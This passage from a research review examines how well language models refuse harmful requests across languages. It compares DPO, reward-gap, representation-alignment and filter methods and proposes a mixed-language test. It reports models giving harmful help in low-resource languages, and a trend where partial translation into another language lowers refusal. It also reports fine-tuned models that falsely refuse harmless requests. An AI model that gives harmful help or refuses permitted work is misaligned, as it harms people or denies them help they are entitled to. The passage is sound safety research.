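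Setting the limits is harder, because test cases are more ambiguous in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues suggest comparing systems with individual native speakers who labelled the same cases. By that standard, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell short. Three of the four that met it were in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. A human benchmark adjusts for the difficulty of the cases, but the annotators' disagreements also affect it.

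Chance also makes the worst language look worse than it is. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The expected gap between the best and worst was 9.2 points with 100 cases per language, and still 4.6 points with 400. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. They recommend shuffling the results between languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

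The same problem affects TukaBench, which has 100 translated prompts per language. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of harmful help on them ranged from 0% in Amharic to 10% in isiXhosa. If its true rate were 4% in all eight languages, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly five or six points, so much of the difference could be noise. Haiku's gap of 56 points is far too large to come from chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that a test needs about 200 cases per language to detect one language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points.

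## Can training make refusal consistent across languages?

Training on harmful requests in several languages can remove most unsafe answers outside English, at least in open models. It often has side effects, such as more false refusals, weaker maths or clumsier writing. In nearly all of this work each request is in a single language, so there is little evidence on whether the training also works when the instruction and the content are in different languages.

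### Learning from pairs of answers

Many of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the unlearning experiments adapted to make "I don't know" more likely than a fact. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a child why the sky is blue", with a short explanation in plain words as the preferred answer and a page of equations as the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to lower

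L = −log σ( β [ log( p(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ p₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( p(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ p₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

The symbols mean the same as in the unlearning formula, so p and p₀ are an answer's probabilities now and before training.

L depends only on how the likelihoods of the two answers change relative to each other. With β = 1, it falls from 0.69 to 0.29 if the plain explanation becomes 1.5 times as likely and the equations half as likely, but also if the plain explanation becomes half as likely and the equations one sixth as likely. DPO can therefore teach a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer without making it better at writing the refusal. The formula also doesn't link a prompt to its translations.

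### Twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares DPO training in English with training in several languages. It covers six languages it classes as high-resource (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and six it classes as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The requests fall into 14 categories of harm, including fraud, hate, weapons and election interference. In every training pair, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one gives harmful help.

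The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in which other developers had disabled refusal. They trained each model on four sets of data and tested it on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
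| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the 70B model, English-only training reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.05% in English, but the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, even though the categories of harm were the same. Training in all twelve languages cut those two rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. But the twelve-language set was twelve times as large, so some of the benefit could come from the extra examples. Training on an English set of the same size (34,668 pairs) would have shown how much.

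The 8B model, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training (2.5%, averaged over all languages) than after twelve-language training (3.5%), although the paper describes the twelve-language set as best for both models. The researchers also trained the 8B model in one language at a time. In seven of the eleven languages other than English, it gave fewer harmful answers after training in English than after training in the language itself. After Latvian-only training, it gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time in Latvian, compared with 6.2% after English-only training, and 35% of the time in English.

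The language of the answers may explain the difference between the models. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Many of its other answers were presumably refusals in English. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language, so it had to refuse Slovenian requests in Slovenian, although it had learned to refuse only in English. If this explanation is right, English-only training made the small model safer partly by making it refuse in English, which the user might not read. The study did not test this.

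Twelve-language training had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many languages. Across nine of the twelve languages plus Chinese and Korean, the average score fell from 52.4% to 52.0% for the 8B model and from 73.0% to 72.7% for the 70B model. Multiple-choice questions don't measure writing quality, though. In a separate test with 50 everyday prompts per language, the 70B model's answers mostly became less correct, especially in low-resource languages. Neither test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Every training pair favoured a refusal, so the training could have increased false refusals without affecting these results.

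### Training on acceptable requests too

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests in their training data. They replaced the harmful words in a request with a labelled slot, translated the rest, and filled the slot in the target language with either harmful or harmless words. "How do I make [item] at home?" could become a question about a weapon or about candles. The slot also kept the complete harmful request from the translating model, which might have refused to translate it.

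They trained several small models on requests in 44 languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table gives percentages before training and after each stage. The last column is the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths.

| Model | Unsafe compliance | False refusal | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
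| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Fine-tuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO reversed most of that increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus. Olmo still refused a fifth of harmless requests. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data. Maths performance fell by a large amount, but Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this may come from the general instruction data they mixed in.

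Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tried the same two steps in Hausa alone. They translated 10,000 English examples, had people correct 3,000 of the translations, and trained Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, an automatic judge counted all 500 of the model's answers to harmful Hausa requests as refusals. But it also rated 96.2% of the answers as poor Hausa, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt, so most were probably capability failures rather than real refusals.

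Fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples raised the share of refusals in at least passable Hausa to 45%, but false refusal rose from 9.6% to 24.5%. DPO then cut false refusal to 11.0%, but the share of poorly written refusals went back up to about 95%. This fits DPO's formula, which rewards preferring one answer over another, regardless of how well either is written. Because the measured refusal rate was 100% throughout, the study can't show whether training made Qwen safer in Hausa.

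### Copying the strength of English refusals

Translated training pairs are often poor, especially in low-resource languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, therefore used the model's own behaviour in English as the target. They measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer *y*⁺ to an unsafe answer *y*⁻ with the reward gap

RG = (1/|*y*⁺|) log p(*y*⁺|*x*) − (1/|*y*⁻|) log p(*y*⁻|*x*)

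where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B the average gap was 1.58 in English, which means that a typical token of the safe answer was about five times as likely as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally likely. Llama gave unsafe answers to 9% of the English requests and 57% of the Swahili ones.

Training then lowers

(β · RG_target − RG_English)²

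with the English gap fixed at its original value. If β is 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 gives a loss of 2.34, and raising the gap to 1.28 cuts the loss to 0.09. DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart, while this loss is zero once the gaps match. A second term keeps the model's English activations close to what they were.

Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that were unsafe on Deng and colleagues' 2023 prompts.

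| Language | Before | DPO | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| Average of six languages | 31.9 | 14.7 | 6.0 |

Gemma-2-9B improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8% on average. The choice of target matters. When the researchers used Llama's weak Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, unsafe answers rose to 58.2%.

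The scoring counts irrelevant answers as unsafe, so some of the improvement may come from fewer confused responses. The method also copies the model's English decisions into other languages, which helps only as far as those decisions are right. If the model barely prefers a refusal in English, the same weak preference becomes the target in Swahili. The researchers checked knowledge, reasoning and conversation after training and found little change on average, but those checks don't measure false refusal.

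### Making translations look alike inside a model

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a term to ordinary one-language safety training that makes a model's internal representations of the same prompt in different languages more nearly collinear. Two lists of numbers are collinear if they lie along the same line, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this carries safety learned in English over to Swahili and Yoruba without any example answers in those languages, so a developer needs only translated prompts. The risk is that training would also push a mistranslated prompt, or a word that is offensive in only one of the languages, towards its supposed equivalent.

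*LASA* uses the layer where a model's activations depend most on meaning and least on language, and so are already similar across languages. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from that layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. This changes the model's weights, unlike the repairs that only adjust activations while a model runs.

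Training used only English, Chinese and Korean, so the Swahili and Bengali results show whether its effect transfers to other languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on the 2023 prompts, including results for DPO and the reward-gap method with the same three training languages.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: Swahili | Llama-3.1-8B: Bengali | Qwen2.5-7B: Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B: Bengali |
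|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46 | 39 | 56 | 27 |
| DPO | 19 | 15 | 47 | 15 |
| Reward gap | 28 | 14 | 46 | 16 |
| *LASA* | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

The reward-gap method loses much of its advantage when Swahili is missing from the training data. The new method transfers better, but Qwen still gave unsafe answers to 25% of the Swahili requests in a harder translated set. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general ability in Swahili and then levelled off, so the classifier will probably help least in languages the model understands worst.

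### Separate filters

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open filters from the company Astroware AI that label a prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. Their training data contains 1.26 million prompts, more than 60% of them translations into 46 languages.

The translated training data for an early version contained only harmful prompts. That version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty, because all the Chinese text it had trained on was harmful. The developers fixed this by also translating a harmless counterpart of each harmful prompt.

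Some of the models used for translation also caused problems by refusing to translate. One refusal written in Swahili entered the data as a harmless prompt because the check for refusals searched only for English phrases. The developers replaced that check with one that compares the meaning of each translation with 16 standard refusals. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them well.

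Softened translations were harder to catch. A second model compared each harmful translation with the English to reject any that had become milder. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Any softened prompt in those languages keeps its "harmful" label, which would teach the filter to flag milder requests in them than in English.

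Language may also still hint at whether a prompt is labelled harmful, since harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English data, 36.1% of the data in African languages, and 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The filter could learn from this to be more lenient with Chinese, the opposite of the original fault. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller filter wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, but the benchmarks are mainly in English, so these scores don't show how well it works in the other languages.

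*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter in five languages and tested it in others, including Swahili. It reports F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged. On one test of toxic text, the filter's F1 was 91.0 in the training languages and 86.9 in three other languages, while the best competing filter scored 78.5 and 61.4. On the 2023 prompts, the scores were 97.4 and 96.2, but nearly all of those prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would do at least as well.

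### Which languages did the training vary?

The DPO and reward-gap studies change the language of the whole request and its answers together. Zhang and colleagues do the same, using 802 translated requests and safe answers to train the safety neurons that languages share. Bu and colleagues' method and the filters need only translated prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses translated requests, 28,000 in ten languages, with no answers from outside the model.

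BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small project that translated the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This worked better than English-only safety training, often even on English tests. Of all this work, the project comes closest to treating the language of the model's own output as a training variable.

None of these methods trains on requests with the instruction in one language and the stated goal or supplied text in another, but two of the studies test prompts that mix languages. On Yoo and colleagues' prompts, which combine several languages, Zhao and colleagues' method reduced Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 18.1% to 1.6%, while DPO reduced it to 5.7%. Yang and colleagues report that their filter keeps working when a prompt switches languages. Training on single-language requests therefore carries over to some mixtures,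 though neither test separates the language of the instruction from that of the goal.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, translating only the goal into Spanish lowered refusal about as much as translating the whole request. If both drops have the same cause, training that restores refusal for fully Spanish requests should also help when only the goal is in Spanish. A developer could easily test this with Neuwinger and colleagues' templates by keeping the template in English and filling the slots in Spanish.

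### A test of success

A good test would use pairs of requests, one harmful and one acceptable, that are as alike as possible in topic, length and wording. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) includes something similar for ten African languages, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each local scenario. The test would present each pair in every combination ℓ = (i, c, a) of instruction, content and response language, and native speakers would check that every version kept its meaning. Stated goals, supplied texts and recalled works would each need a separate set of pairs. Cases where changing the language changes the likely harm would also need their own set, because the right decision in those cases depends on which kind of invariance a developer wants.

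With three languages and 200 pairs, this comes to 27 × 400 = 10,800 answers per model. Ten languages would require 400,000. A smaller version could use only the ten single-language combinations and the 270 that differ from one of them in a single place. At least one language should have little training text. Every prompt should specify the response language, even when it matches the language of the instruction, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusals of lyrics depended on whether the prompt contained such a sentence.

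Graders would record refusal, usable help and capability failure separately for each answer. Azime and colleagues found that models often fail to help with unsafe prompts in African languages because their answers are inadequate, not because they refuse. A single score could then be

S(ℓ) is the share of pairs in which the model refuses the harmful request, gives no usable help with it, and gives usable help with the acceptable one.

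A model scores zero if it refuses everything, helps with everything, or writes nonsense. The separate counts would show which of these faults lowered the score.

A model can score well when the instruction, content and answer are all in one language but poorly when languages are mixed. Suppose it scores 60% in the three combinations with an English instruction and Yoruba content, whatever the answer language, and 96% in the other 24. The mean is 92%, and single-language tests in English, Spanish and Yoruba each give 96%. Researchers should therefore report the lowest score beside the mean. Since the lowest of 27 scores will look bad partly by chance, they could use half the pairs to find the worst combination and the other half to measure it.

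To test the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same number of examples, so that quantity can't explain the result as it might in the European study. One copy would be trained only on single-language requests, and the other also on requests that mix languages. Researchers would then test both on new requests, including some in a language that neither had been trained on. If the second copy scored clearly higher in the worst combination, developers would have a reason to train on mixed requests. If the scores were the same, they could keep translating whole requests, which is much simpler.
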